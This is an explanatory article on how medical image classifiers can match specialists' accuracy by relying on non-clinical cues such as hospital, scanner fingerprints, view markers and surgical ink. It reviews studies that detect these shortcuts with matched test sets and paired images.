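# Medical imaging models that match experts by using different cues

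## How a model can be right for a different reason than a doctor

A medical image classifier is a program that estimates from a scan, such as a chest X-ray or a prostate MRI, how likely it is that the patient has a particular disease. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, and in many published comparisons they have done about as well as specialist doctors. But a classifier can give the same answers as a radiologist without using the same signs in the image. In a number of documented cases, good scores depended on the make of the scanner, a label on the film, the patient's position or signs of the patient's age.

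A model's *route* consists of the cues in an image that produce its answer and the steps from those cues to the answer. A doctor's route usually includes *expert concepts*, the findings that clinicians name and use in diagnosis, such as a narrowed joint space in an arthritic knee or ground-glass opacity (a hazy patch on an image of the lung). A *route mismatch* occurs when a model and an expert give the same answer from different cues.

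### Why training rewards any cue that works

Radiologists learn from teachers and textbooks which findings matter, but nobody specifies these findings for a neural network. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure with the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Developers collect chest X-rays that humans have labelled "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax" and feed the raw pixels through a series of layers, each of which responds to some aspect of the picture, such as an edge or a pattern. The last layer outputs a likelihood. The network learns during training which features connect the pixels to the label, and these may include features no human had noticed.

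Training works by penalty. The most common penalty, called cross-entropy, is for each image

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the label is "diseased" and 0 if it is "healthy", and p is the network's output. For a diseased patient, an output of 0.1 costs 2.30, an output of 0.5 costs 0.69, and an output of 0.9 costs only 0.11. After each batch of images, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers so as to lower the total. The formula has no term for where p came from. An output of 0.9 that rests on the collapsed lung earns exactly as much as an output of 0.9 that rests on the tube a surgeon put in to treat it. The pressure to improve also fades as p approaches y, so once an easy cue has brought the outputs close to the labels, little remains to push the network towards a harder one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep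 Neural Networks*, give this as one reason why networks so often settle on simple predictors.

In their paper's toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when position no longer matched shape. At least three rules would have worked on the first set of new pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended rule. A convolutional network, the type most common in medical imaging, could not have relied on location here because of its design. The example shows that a network can succeed by using an unintended cue, but not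 how often this happens with scans.

*In-domain* accuracy is measured on data where the training correlations still hold, and *out-of-domain* accuracy on data where they are broken or reversed. Many papers use "i.i.d." and "o.o.d." for much the same distinction. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, so it can fail elsewhere. Location was a shortcut for "star". Grass is a shortcut for "cow" in photographs of animals, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that collecting far more photographs does not remove it, since most of the cows will still be standing on grass.

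In medical data, shortcuts often enter through a *confounder*, a factor linked both to how the image looks and to whether the patient has the disease. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) use patient sex as the confounder in an experiment on chest X-rays of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). If effusion occurs mostly in one sex in the training set, a model can predict it from signs of that sex in the image, but those predictions go wrong when the pattern is reversed in the test data. Müller and Berens note that researchers use "shortcut" and "confounder" loosely for the same phenomenon. It helps to distinguish the confounder, which is a fact about the patients or how the hospital scanned them, from the shortcut, which is the trace of that fact in the image.

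Whether a network relies on a cue can depend on how predictive the cue is early in training. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) includes experiments that laid textures over everyday photographs and controlled how well the texture predicted the label early in training. When it predicted the label well, the networks scored high as long as texture and object agreed but often failed when the two conflicted. They handled conflict better when the texture was visible but less predictive. Degrading the picture did not reliably help, because a network can still benefit from learning a poor-quality cue if it predicts the label. The benefit of good early training also faded quickly once later training data brought the shortcut back. This should worry medical developers, who routinely take a network trained on other images and train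 it further on a smaller set of scans, though the experiments did not use scans.

### What "expert-level" means

"Expert-level" describes a model's scores. The usual score is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since doctors mostly answer yes or no, comparisons with them also use sensitivity, the share of diseased cases caught, and specificity, the share of healthy cases cleared.

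It also matters where the test images come from. An *internal test* uses new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and an *external test* uses images from other hospitals. A local habit that links some mark to a disease will normally appear in both the training and internal test images, so an internal test cannot expose it. External tests are still the exception. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large, general-purpose pretrained models to medical images, and could confirm an independent external test in 173 of them.

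The best-known evidence that models match doctors is a 2019 meta-analysis, *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*. Pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for models and 86.4% for health professionals, and pooled specificity was 92.5% and 90.5%. These figures use the most accurate result from each of 14 studies, the only ones of the 82 included that ran an external test and gave models and professionals the same sample. Nagendran and colleagues also found limited evidence. Of the 81 non-randomised studies they reviewed, 61 had abstracts describing AI as at least comparable to clinicians, but only nine were prospective and the median comparison group was four experts. Direct comparisons were still scarce in June 2026, at least for knee injuries. Only four of the 31 studies pooled in *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic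 accuracy to radiologists for anterior cruciate ligament tears on MRI* tested AI and radiologists on the same data. In those four, sensitivity was 0.90 for AI and 0.85 for radiologists, and specificity was almost equal.

*What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist Assessment* (Hall, 2026) describes PI-CAI-2B, a model trained on 18,471 prostate scans and tested on three outside groups of patients. The AUCs were 0.84, 0.86 and 0.89, and the investigators judged the model comparable to standard-of-care readings. Its errors varied with the setting. At one threshold, the model found over 26% more high-grade cancers in one screening group but also led to more than twice as many unnecessary biopsies. In another group, it cut unnecessary biopsies by over 19% and found about as many significant cancers. These differences may come from the mix of patients and are not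 evidence of a shortcut. But the figures don't show which features of the scan the model used. The three external tests rule out reliance on cues specific to one hospital, but not on many other cues.

Geirhos and colleagues use the term "same strategy assumption" for the inference that two systems work the same way because they perform equally well, and they trace it to animal psychology. They give an example they heard from Nicholas Rawlins, in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart fine shades of colour. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, and it turned out that they were smelling the paint.

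### Readable, used, harmful

Researchers need separate evidence to show that an unexpected cue can be read from the image, that the model uses it, and that using it does harm. Discussions of such cues often treat these three claims as one.

To show that a cue is readable, researchers train a second classifier to predict it, for example the hospital or the patient's sex, from the image or from the model's internal numbers. Success proves only that the information is present. Phuntsho and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment on UNI, a model for microscope slides of tissue. The source hospital could be predicted from UNI's internal numbers with an AUC of 0.948. After a correction reduced this to 0.579, the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so diagnosis needed almost none of the hospital information.

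Showing that a model uses a cue requires some kind of intervention or control. A researcher can alter the cue and leave the anatomy alone, break the link between cue and disease in the test set, or scan the same specimen on two machines and see whether the prediction changes. Without such a test, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, infer that a model may be taking shortcuts through age, sex and race, because models can detect these traits from images and the same models diagnose some groups less well. They are right to say "may" because, as Phuntsho and colleagues argue for chest X-rays, neither finding identifies the cue behind a prediction, and a group can get worse results for other reasons, such as having few examples in the training set.

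How much harm a cue does depends on whether it still tracks the disease outside the training data. If a mark appears on 80% of diseased images and 20% of healthy ones, a model that uses only the mark has an AUC of 0.80. In a hospital where the mark is unrelated to the disease, the AUC is 0.50, and where the percentages are reversed it is 0.20, which is worse than guessing. In *Source Matters* (2024), Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues added a small tag to a growing share of the diseased images in a training set, then tested the models on images where only the healthy cases carried it. On chest X-rays, in-domain AUC rose as the tag became more reliable, while out-of-domain AUC fell. On CT scans, the out-of-domain AUC of a model pretrained on everyday photographs dropped from 0.84 to 0.02, so the model ranked nearly every healthy scan above nearly every diseased one. A model pretrained on medical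 scans fell to 0.22. Smoothing the images too slightly for people to see did comparable damage to the model pretrained on photographs. These are worst cases, since real hospitals seldom reverse a correlation so completely, but they show both that the models used the cue and that it harmed their performance.

A model can also use a non-clinical cue harmlessly, or even benefit from it. Phuntsho and colleagues point out that the scanner or the hospital may be associated with how severe a disease is or why a doctor referred the patient, so removing all of that information can discard something useful along with the shortcut.

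### Three kinds of non-expert route

A model can score well at one hospital by using a cue that fails at another. For example, a hospital might send patients with suspected tuberculosis to an old X-ray machine that leaves a faint grain on every film. A model trained there could score well by using a shortcut, calling any grainy film tuberculosis. That shortcut would be useless at a second hospital that uses the same kind of machine mostly to X-ray broken ribs.

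Other cues predict disease everywhere without being signs of it. Suppose a model for knee arthritis responds only to how old the bones look. Arthritis becomes more common with age in every country, so the model would keep passing external tests. It would also flag healthy eighty-year-olds and miss a thirty-five-year-old with early damage. The cue fails only in comparisons between patients of the same age, which are close to the comparisons a doctor needs, because the doctor already knows the patient's age.

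The remaining possibility is that the model uses a real sign of disease that doctors had not recognised. Suppose a model detects early pancreatic cancer from a slight change in the texture of the fat around the gland, which no textbook mentions, and pathologists later find that the tumour causes this change. The model's different cue would then be a medical discovery. Geirhos and colleagues remark that matching the human rule is not always the aim in medicine, since people may want a system that does better than they do.

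A model can match a doctor's accuracy by relying on grainy film, age-related changes in bone, or a real sign of disease that doctors have not recognised. Testing it on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data will not distinguish these cases. Testing on images from other hospitals exposes a reliance on grainy film, but models that use either of the other two cues still pass. Telling those two apart requires testing on patients of similar age, and then explaining biologically why the sign should be there.

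### Where the cues come from

Juodelyte and colleagues sort the possible confounders in medical images using their Medical Imaging Contextualized Confounder Taxonomy (MICCAT), which first separates those that belong to the patient from those that belong to the surroundings.

| Level | Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Demographic | Standard personal attributes | Age, sex, race |
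| Patient | Anatomical | Properties of the organs and body, variations in the disease | Breast density, body build |
| Environment | External | Objects and marks in the picture | Tags, hospital devices, chest drains, left/right markers, surgeon's ink on skin |
| Environment | Imaging | Traits of the imaging process | Noise, motion blur, smoothing software, brightness differences between machines |

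Demographic attributes often stand in for image features. In close-up photographs of skin, for example, ethnicity may affect a model's predictions only through skin colour, in which case a remedy aimed at skin colour would be more precise. A chest drain is easy to see, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations* (2025) also cites networks that use cues people cannot see, so looking through the images is not a sufficient check. The table has no row for "hospital" because a model has no direct access to where a scan was made, only to the tags, devices and brightness levels that differ between hospitals.

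Researchers have found models that use different cues than doctors by checking the models against patient and hospital records, as in well-known studies of pneumonia and hip fracture. They have also compared groups of images, ideally in a *matched test set*, where diseased and healthy cases are alike in the suspected confounders. Some have edited images to make *counterfactual images*, either altering a chosen feature or changing just enough to flip the model's answer. Others have drawn *saliency maps*, which mark the regions that most affected the output, or withheld the image altogether. Researchers have also tried to prevent the mismatch, for example with *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict the concepts experts use and then compute the diagnosis from those predictions alone.

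## Hospital, scanner and ordering cues found from patient records

Hospitals store information about each scan, such as which machine took it, which department ordered it, how urgent the order was and how old the patient was. Researchers can use these records to test what a model relies on without examining its internal workings. For example, if accuracy drops when researchers match the diseased and healthy patients in the test set by ordering department, the model was relying on something associated with the department.

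### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to find signs of pneumonia and used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and Indiana University's network 3,807. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of films were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana films came from outpatients. The labels also differed, because the labelling software for Mount Sinai counted a film as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only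 as a possibility.

Zech and colleagues trained one model on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both, and kept Indiana as an external test. The AUCs were:

| Training films | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

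The best-known result is the joint model's fall from 0.931 on the pooled internal test to 0.815 in Indiana. But the model scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on the NIH films when tested separately at the two hospitals that supplied its training data. It reached 0.931 only when films from both hospitals were pooled.

To see how a mixture can score higher than both of its parts, imagine a program that ignores the lungs and only names the hospital. It gives every Mount Sinai film a 1 and every NIH film a 0. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of pneumonia films that come from Mount Sinai, and its specificity, c, is the share of healthy films that come from NIH. AUC compares every diseased film with every healthy one. The program ranks a pair correctly when the diseased film is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, which happens with probability sc. When both come from the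 same hospital the scores tie, and a tie counts as half. So

AUC = sc + ½[s(1 − c) + (1 − s)c] = (s + c)/2

In the full dataset, Mount Sinai had 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia films, so s is 0.915. NIH had 110,767 of the 138,648 healthy films, so c is 0.799. Their average is 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran such a program on the test films and got 0.861, well above what any of their real models scored within a single hospital.

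By the same counts, about 73% of all diseased–healthy pairs match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. Another 18% fall within Mount Sinai, 7% within NIH, and 2% match a diseased NIH patient with a healthy one from Mount Sinai. If the joint model ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, and within each hospital did exactly as well as the table shows, its pooled AUC would be 0.929, almost the same as the measured 0.931.

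The joint model's AUC dropped from 0.931 in the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana, but the pooled figure is misleading. The Indiana AUC is no worse than the model achieved at either of its own two hospitals, and it is higher than either single-hospital model achieved in Indiana. That ordering is uncertain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia films and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Zech and colleagues set the threshold in each test to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. The joint model then cleared 70.6% of the healthy films in the pooled test, but only 45.1% at Mount Sinai alone, 23.4% at NIH and 23.0% in Indiana.

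Some of the separation between the hospitals may not come from a shortcut. The model trained only on Mount Sinai films could not have learned how the two hospitals' images differ, yet it also scored higher on the pooled films than on either hospital's films alone. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, so their lungs may have looked worse.

To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and men and women had it equally often. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

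| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Internal AUC (pooled) | External AUC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The models performed better internally as the hospital became more predictive of the disease. This is good evidence that they used the hospital as a cue, because the cohorts were designed to differ only in this respect. The evidence that using this cue harmed their performance on external data is weaker. External AUC was lower for all four unbalanced cohorts than for the balanced one, but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap with the balanced cohort's.

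A network could also identify the hospital from the film. Trained only for this task, a separate network was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films, over 99.9% in both cases, and for 95.6% of Indiana films. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner to mark the patient's left or right, a kind of marker that models for COVID-19 also used. But the network did not need the token. It divided each film into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that the differences between hospitals' films come from how hospitals take, process or compress their images, in which case cropping the corners would not remove them.

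### The same inflation in breast screening

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, found the same effect in breast screening and called it the "AUC paradox". They trained a cancer classifier on 120,112 American exams from Washington University in St. Louis and 16,693 British exams from a National Health Service collection. In the test set, cancer was present in 0.9% of the American screening exams and 31.4% of the British ones, because the British collection had been enriched with cancer cases. The model's AUC was 0.945 on the pooled exams, but only 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British ones. By the formula above, a program that identified only the country of each exam would score 0.876 on the pooled exams, higher than the model scored on the American exams.

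Tsue and colleagues checked whether the model favoured one country. They made one test set from British cancers and healthy American exams, where knowing the country helps, and another from American cancers and healthy British exams, where it hurts. The model's AUCs on the two sets differed by 0.367. When they retrained the model with cancers and healthy exams drawn equally from both countries, the difference shrank to 0.092. AUC rose to 0.861 on the American exams and 0.918 on the British ones, but fell from 0.945 to 0.920 on the two countries' exams pooled together. A developer choosing by pooled AUC would have picked the original model, which did worse in both countries.

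Pooling can inflate a model's score even when the exams come from a single hospital. Some of the American exams were diagnostic, done because a woman had a symptom or a suspicious finding, and cancer was about eleven times as common in these as in routine screening. The retrained model scored 0.861 on screening exams, 0.862 on diagnostic exams and 0.903 on the two together. In a simulation, Tsue and colleagues gave two datasets the same true AUC of 0.7, set prevalence at 20% in the first and 80% in the second, and shifted the second set's scores upwards. The pooled AUC was 0.85. Pooling can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model tends to give higher scores to exams from the site with less disease. They advise reporting each site separately or balancing prevalence between sites before pooling. The American screening test set included only 102 cancers, and all the test exams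 came from the same two sources as the training exams, so the study does not show how any of these models would perform on exams from a third source.

### Predictions that the anatomy cannot explain

In another experiment, Tsue and colleagues removed the breast from every image and left only the view markers, the labels burned into a mammogram to show which breast it is and the angle of the picture. A model trained to predict cancer from these images had an AUC of 0.691 on the American exams and 0.542 on the British ones, barely better than chance. Among the American images, 2.6% of those without a marker came from a cancer case, compared with 1.2% of those with one, and Tsue and colleagues conclude that the model was using missing markers. But a rule based only on whether a marker is present would have an AUC of about 0.59 across all the American test images, so the model may also have used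 the markers' appearance or their pattern across the images of an exam.

The experiment shows that the markers carried information about cancer at one hospital, but not whether a model would use them when the image also includes the breast. Tsue and colleagues erased everything outside the breast before training the model that scored 0.945, so the markers cannot have caused the pooling effect.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained models on thousands of knee X-rays to predict whether patients abstained from refried beans or from beer. NYU's summary of the study describes the accuracy as high, though the predictions have no medical basis. Hill told Dartmouth Health, whose researchers led the work, that it was "almost like dealing with an alien intelligence."

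What people eat and drink varies with their age, sex and where they live, and any of these could leave a trace in an X-ray, through the bones or through the clinic's equipment. A model could therefore do better than chance at predicting from a knee X-ray whether someone eats beans, even if eating beans has no effect on the knee. So a good score for an unexpected trait does not show that the trait is visible in the body. This case does not tell us how often models trained on real diagnoses rely on indirect cues, since an absurd label leaves the model no other cues to use.

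### Hip fractures and matched test sets

Zech and colleagues found that a hospital may not avoid these problems by training a model only on its own images. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency department films without error in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the archive stored with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the films by hand.

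Several of the same researchers then studied hip fractures at Mount Sinai in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). They used 23,557 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and about 3% of the X-rays had a fracture label. For each X-ray, they collected five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, reported pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the department, scanner, technician, order priority and waiting time.

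Their networks predicted every one of these variables from the X-ray better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. For fracture itself, it was 0.78. (The introduction to *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, cites this work for the claim that the scanner predicted fractures perfectly, but the perfect score was for identifying the scanner.) A model that used only the hospital variables, without the image, predicted fracture better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

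None of this proves that the image model relied on the scanner or the priority of the order. To find out, Badgeley and colleagues built matched test sets, in four steps:

1. Take all 207 test films that show a fracture.
2. Compare the record of each one with the record of every film without a fracture, using Gower's dissimilarity. For a number such as age, this is the difference divided by the full range in the data. For a category such as scanner model, it is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they don't. The average over all the variables is the distance between the two records.
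3. Pair each fracture film with the closest film that is still available, and discard the films left over.
4. Run the trained model on the new set without changing it.

For example, two patients aged 80 and 76, in a dataset where ages span 80 years, had films taken on the same scanner but ordered by different departments. Their distances are 0.05 for age, 0 for scanner and 1 for department, which average 0.35. A 70-year-old with the same scanner and department as the 80-year-old would be a closer match to that patient, at about 0.04.

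Before matching, an urgent order from the emergency department makes a fracture more likely, so a model can gain by detecting signs of urgency. After matching, urgent orders are about as common among the healthy patients as among those with fractures. A model that relies only on urgency should then fall to an AUC of 0.5, while one that responds to the break in the bone should lose little. The results were:

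| Patients without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| All in the test set | 0.78 |
| Random selection, one per fracture | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The random selection is a control, showing that shrinking the test set and raising the share of fractures to half does not by itself lower the score. With full matching, the model could no longer be distinguished from guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone made almost no difference, so researchers who balance only these two, as some do, would have found no problem with this model.

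It is less clear how much each cue contributed. When Badgeley and colleagues matched on the patients' symptoms, they also happened to equalize the fracture rate between the two busiest scanners, presumably because staff send different patients to different machines. Part of the fall from 0.76 to 0.67 may therefore come from the loss of scanner cues. Matching may also leave harder cases. A patient without a fracture who resembles a fracture patient in every recorded way is likely to be old and to have just fallen, and may have thin or worn bones in which a fracture is hard to rule out. That could explain some loss of accuracy, but a model that could really see fractures would probably have stayed more than 0.02 above chance.

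The model was also weak, which limits how far its results apply to other models. Badgeley and colleagues wanted to train many models quickly, so they shrank each film to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and compressed the output to ten numbers. Thin fracture lines were unlikely to remain detectable after this processing, and there were only 572 fracture films to learn from. The model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers.

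### The detector that passed

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a second hip fracture model and got the opposite result. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues had developed this model in Adelaide and reported an AUC of 0.994 in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017). In the test, its AUC was 0.99 against a random selection of patients without a fracture and remained 0.99 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.0) against fully matched patients.

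The two models differed in almost every respect:

| | Mount Sinai model | Gale and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Emergency, inpatient and outpatient | Emergency |
| Share with a fracture | 3% | 12% |
| Labels | Software reading the clinical notes | Partly curated by hand |
| Input to the classifier | Whole film, 299 × 299 pixels | Hip joint only, 1024 × 1024 pixels |
| AUC, random selection | 0.77 | 0.99 |
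| AUC, fully matched | 0.52 | 0.99 |

Gale and colleagues trained one network to find the hip joint and crop the film around it, then gave the cropped image to a second network at high resolution. Cropping removes the edges of the film, where tokens and text usually are, and high resolution preserves fine breaks in the bone. Badgeley and colleagues consider both likely reasons for the better result, along with more fractures and more accurate labels. They did not vary these factors one at a time, so nobody knows which mattered.

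The test in Adelaide was also less demanding, because fewer variables were available for matching, but the result is still strong evidence in the detector's favour. The full set of hospital variables at Mount Sinai predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89. A shortcut could produce 0.99 only if some mark of the scanner or the department separated fractures from healthy hips almost without exception, and hospital variables were less strongly associated with fracture in Adelaide than in New York. The detector is much more likely to be responding to the fracture, or to something that nearly always accompanies one. The test films came from the same hospital as the training films, so the result doesn't show how the detector would perform elsewhere.

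Together, the two results make the matched test set more credible as a method, because a low score would mean little if matching greatly lowered every model's score.

### Limits of the records

Researchers can match only on recorded variables. At Mount Sinai, for example, no recorded variable described the inverted Fujifilm images. Matching on the department or the scanner would have caught that cue indirectly, but a cue unrelated to any recorded variable would remain however careful the matching, and the model would still pass the test. Badgeley and colleagues had to estimate missing values for body mass index and several hospital variables, which makes the matches less exact. They also point out that the largest public collections of X-rays lack scanner details and hospital variables, so outsiders cannot run this test on the models that most people train.

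A failed test doesn't show which pixels mattered. The Mount Sinai model's AUC of 0.52 after matching means that it depended on traces of the 19 recorded variables, but the trace might have been a token on the film, the film's brightness or the look of an old person's bones. A passed test doesn't identify the cue either, because a detector can be free of all the recorded confounders and still use a sign of fracture that no radiologist would name.

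Dependence on a recorded variable does not always make a model less useful, either. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a system working entirely on its own may as well use every clue it can get. Problems arise when a doctor combines its output with facts the doctor already knows. Suppose a patient has just had a fall. The doctor raises the estimated risk of fracture for that reason, then raises it again because the model's score is high. If the score is high partly because the X-ray carries signs of a fall, the doctor has counted the fall twice.

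Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with naive Bayes, a formula that treats the image score and the patient's traits as independent evidence. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the traits together, which could account for the overlap between them. When they added the hospital variables, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91. The losses are small, and the formula only roughly approximates a doctor. Still, this kind of harm can occur in the hospital where the model was trained, and an external test is not designed to find it.

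### Tissue slides in 2025 and 2026

Much larger models have since appeared, above all in pathology, where developers pretrain "foundation models" on millions of microscope images of tissue and others adapt them to particular diagnoses. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models and found that their internal numbers predicted the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. When a classifier built on one of these models got the cancer type wrong, the cause tended to be the image's similarity to images of other cancer types from the same centre.

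The follow-up, the PathoROB benchmark, appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. It covers 20 models, about 100,000 small patches of tissue, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed it with the company Aignostics and others, reports that a patch's hospital could be identified from the models' internal numbers with 88–98% accuracy. The benchmark's "robustness index" is high when the patches a model places close together share a tissue type but come from different hospitals, and low when they share a hospital but not a tissue type. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which discusses an earlier version of the work, scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692).

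In the model Phikon-v2, patches from one dataset fell into two groups by hospital. In Virchow2, they divided mainly into normal tissue and tumour, and secondarily by hospital. Such maps show that the hospital can be identified, but they don't prove that a diagnosis depends on it. However, BIFOLD also reports that one model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

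Two papers from July 2026 suggest that the measurements are reasonably stable and that the weakness can be reduced. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applied a different measure to 20 models and ranked them in nearly the same order on three benchmarks. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 with further training.

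### Identical machines with different fingerprints

A study that uses only one model of scanner can still have differences between machines. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four photoacoustic machines of the same commercial model and found that each left its own pattern in the images, caused by broken sensors, electrical noise and differences in the laser. Photoacoustic imaging is a newer technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. It can map the oxygen in blood, which makes it promising for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs.

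Two scanners had imaged the calves of 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients. Bender and colleagues applied a series of corrections that removed most of the visible differences between their images, then trained a network to identify which scanner had produced each image. Its AUC was 1.0. The AUC was 0.98 when the network was given only a 3-millimetre square of the image, and 0.74 when that square contained a single wavelength of light. The disease was much harder to detect than the scanner, with an AUC of about 0.77.

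They then chose training images so that the machine and the disease were correlated to a known degree. If both machines contribute equally and half the people are ill, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the people scanned on one machine have the disease, compared with 25% on the other. A classifier trained on such data did well when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one, and got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and then reversed. It tended to classify people scanned on the first machine as ill and those scanned on the second as healthy. Some bias appeared even at a correlation of 0.25 (62.5% against 37.5%), an imbalance that could easily occur by chance in a small study. A classifier trained on data with no such correlation did about equally well on every test set, even though its early layers contained plenty of information about the machine.

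This experiment separates what a network can detect from what it uses more clearly than the hospital studies do, because the researchers controlled the correlation themselves. However, the two machines differed slightly, since only one was a version certified for sale in Europe. Two copies of the same version may differ less. Using a single machine would not remove the risk, because sensors wear out and manufacturers update the software. If a team scanned all its patients in the spring and its healthy volunteers in the autumn, a network could tell the groups apart by these changes.

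## Skin ink, rulers and chest drains found by comparing groups of images

Hospital records rarely mention whether a photograph of a mole has pen marks on it or whether an X-ray shows a tube in the patient's chest. But researchers can sort the images by eye and check whether a model's accuracy depends on the marks or tubes.

One way to test whether a model relies on an object, such as a chest drain, is to label each test image for whether it shows the object, then score the trained model separately on the images with and without it. This subgroup comparison needs no new images and works on a commercial product whose internals are secret. However, the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, patients with a chest drain might have had larger lung collapses, which would be easier to see even without the drain.

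The other way is to photograph the same lesion with and without the object. The patient and the disease stay the same, so a consistent change in the model's answers almost certainly comes from the object. This paired comparison gives stronger evidence that the model uses the cue, but it only suits objects that researchers can add without harm, such as ink on the skin around a mole. They can't put a drain in a healthy chest for an experiment.

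### Surgical ink

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a purple dye, before they cut it out, so in a collection of old images, ink may be more common around melanomas than around harmless moles. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested whether ink affected a classifier approved for sale in Europe as a medical device. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified close-ups taken through a lighted lens.

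Winkler and colleagues imaged 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink. They then cropped the inked images by hand to leave the ink out. Converted from percentages into counts, the results were:

| Images | Melanomas caught | Benign moles called melanoma | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
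| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. Because the moles were the same with and without ink, this is good evidence that the model used the ink and that the ink did harm. The model also caught one more melanoma with the ink, but this means little because there were only 23 melanomas.

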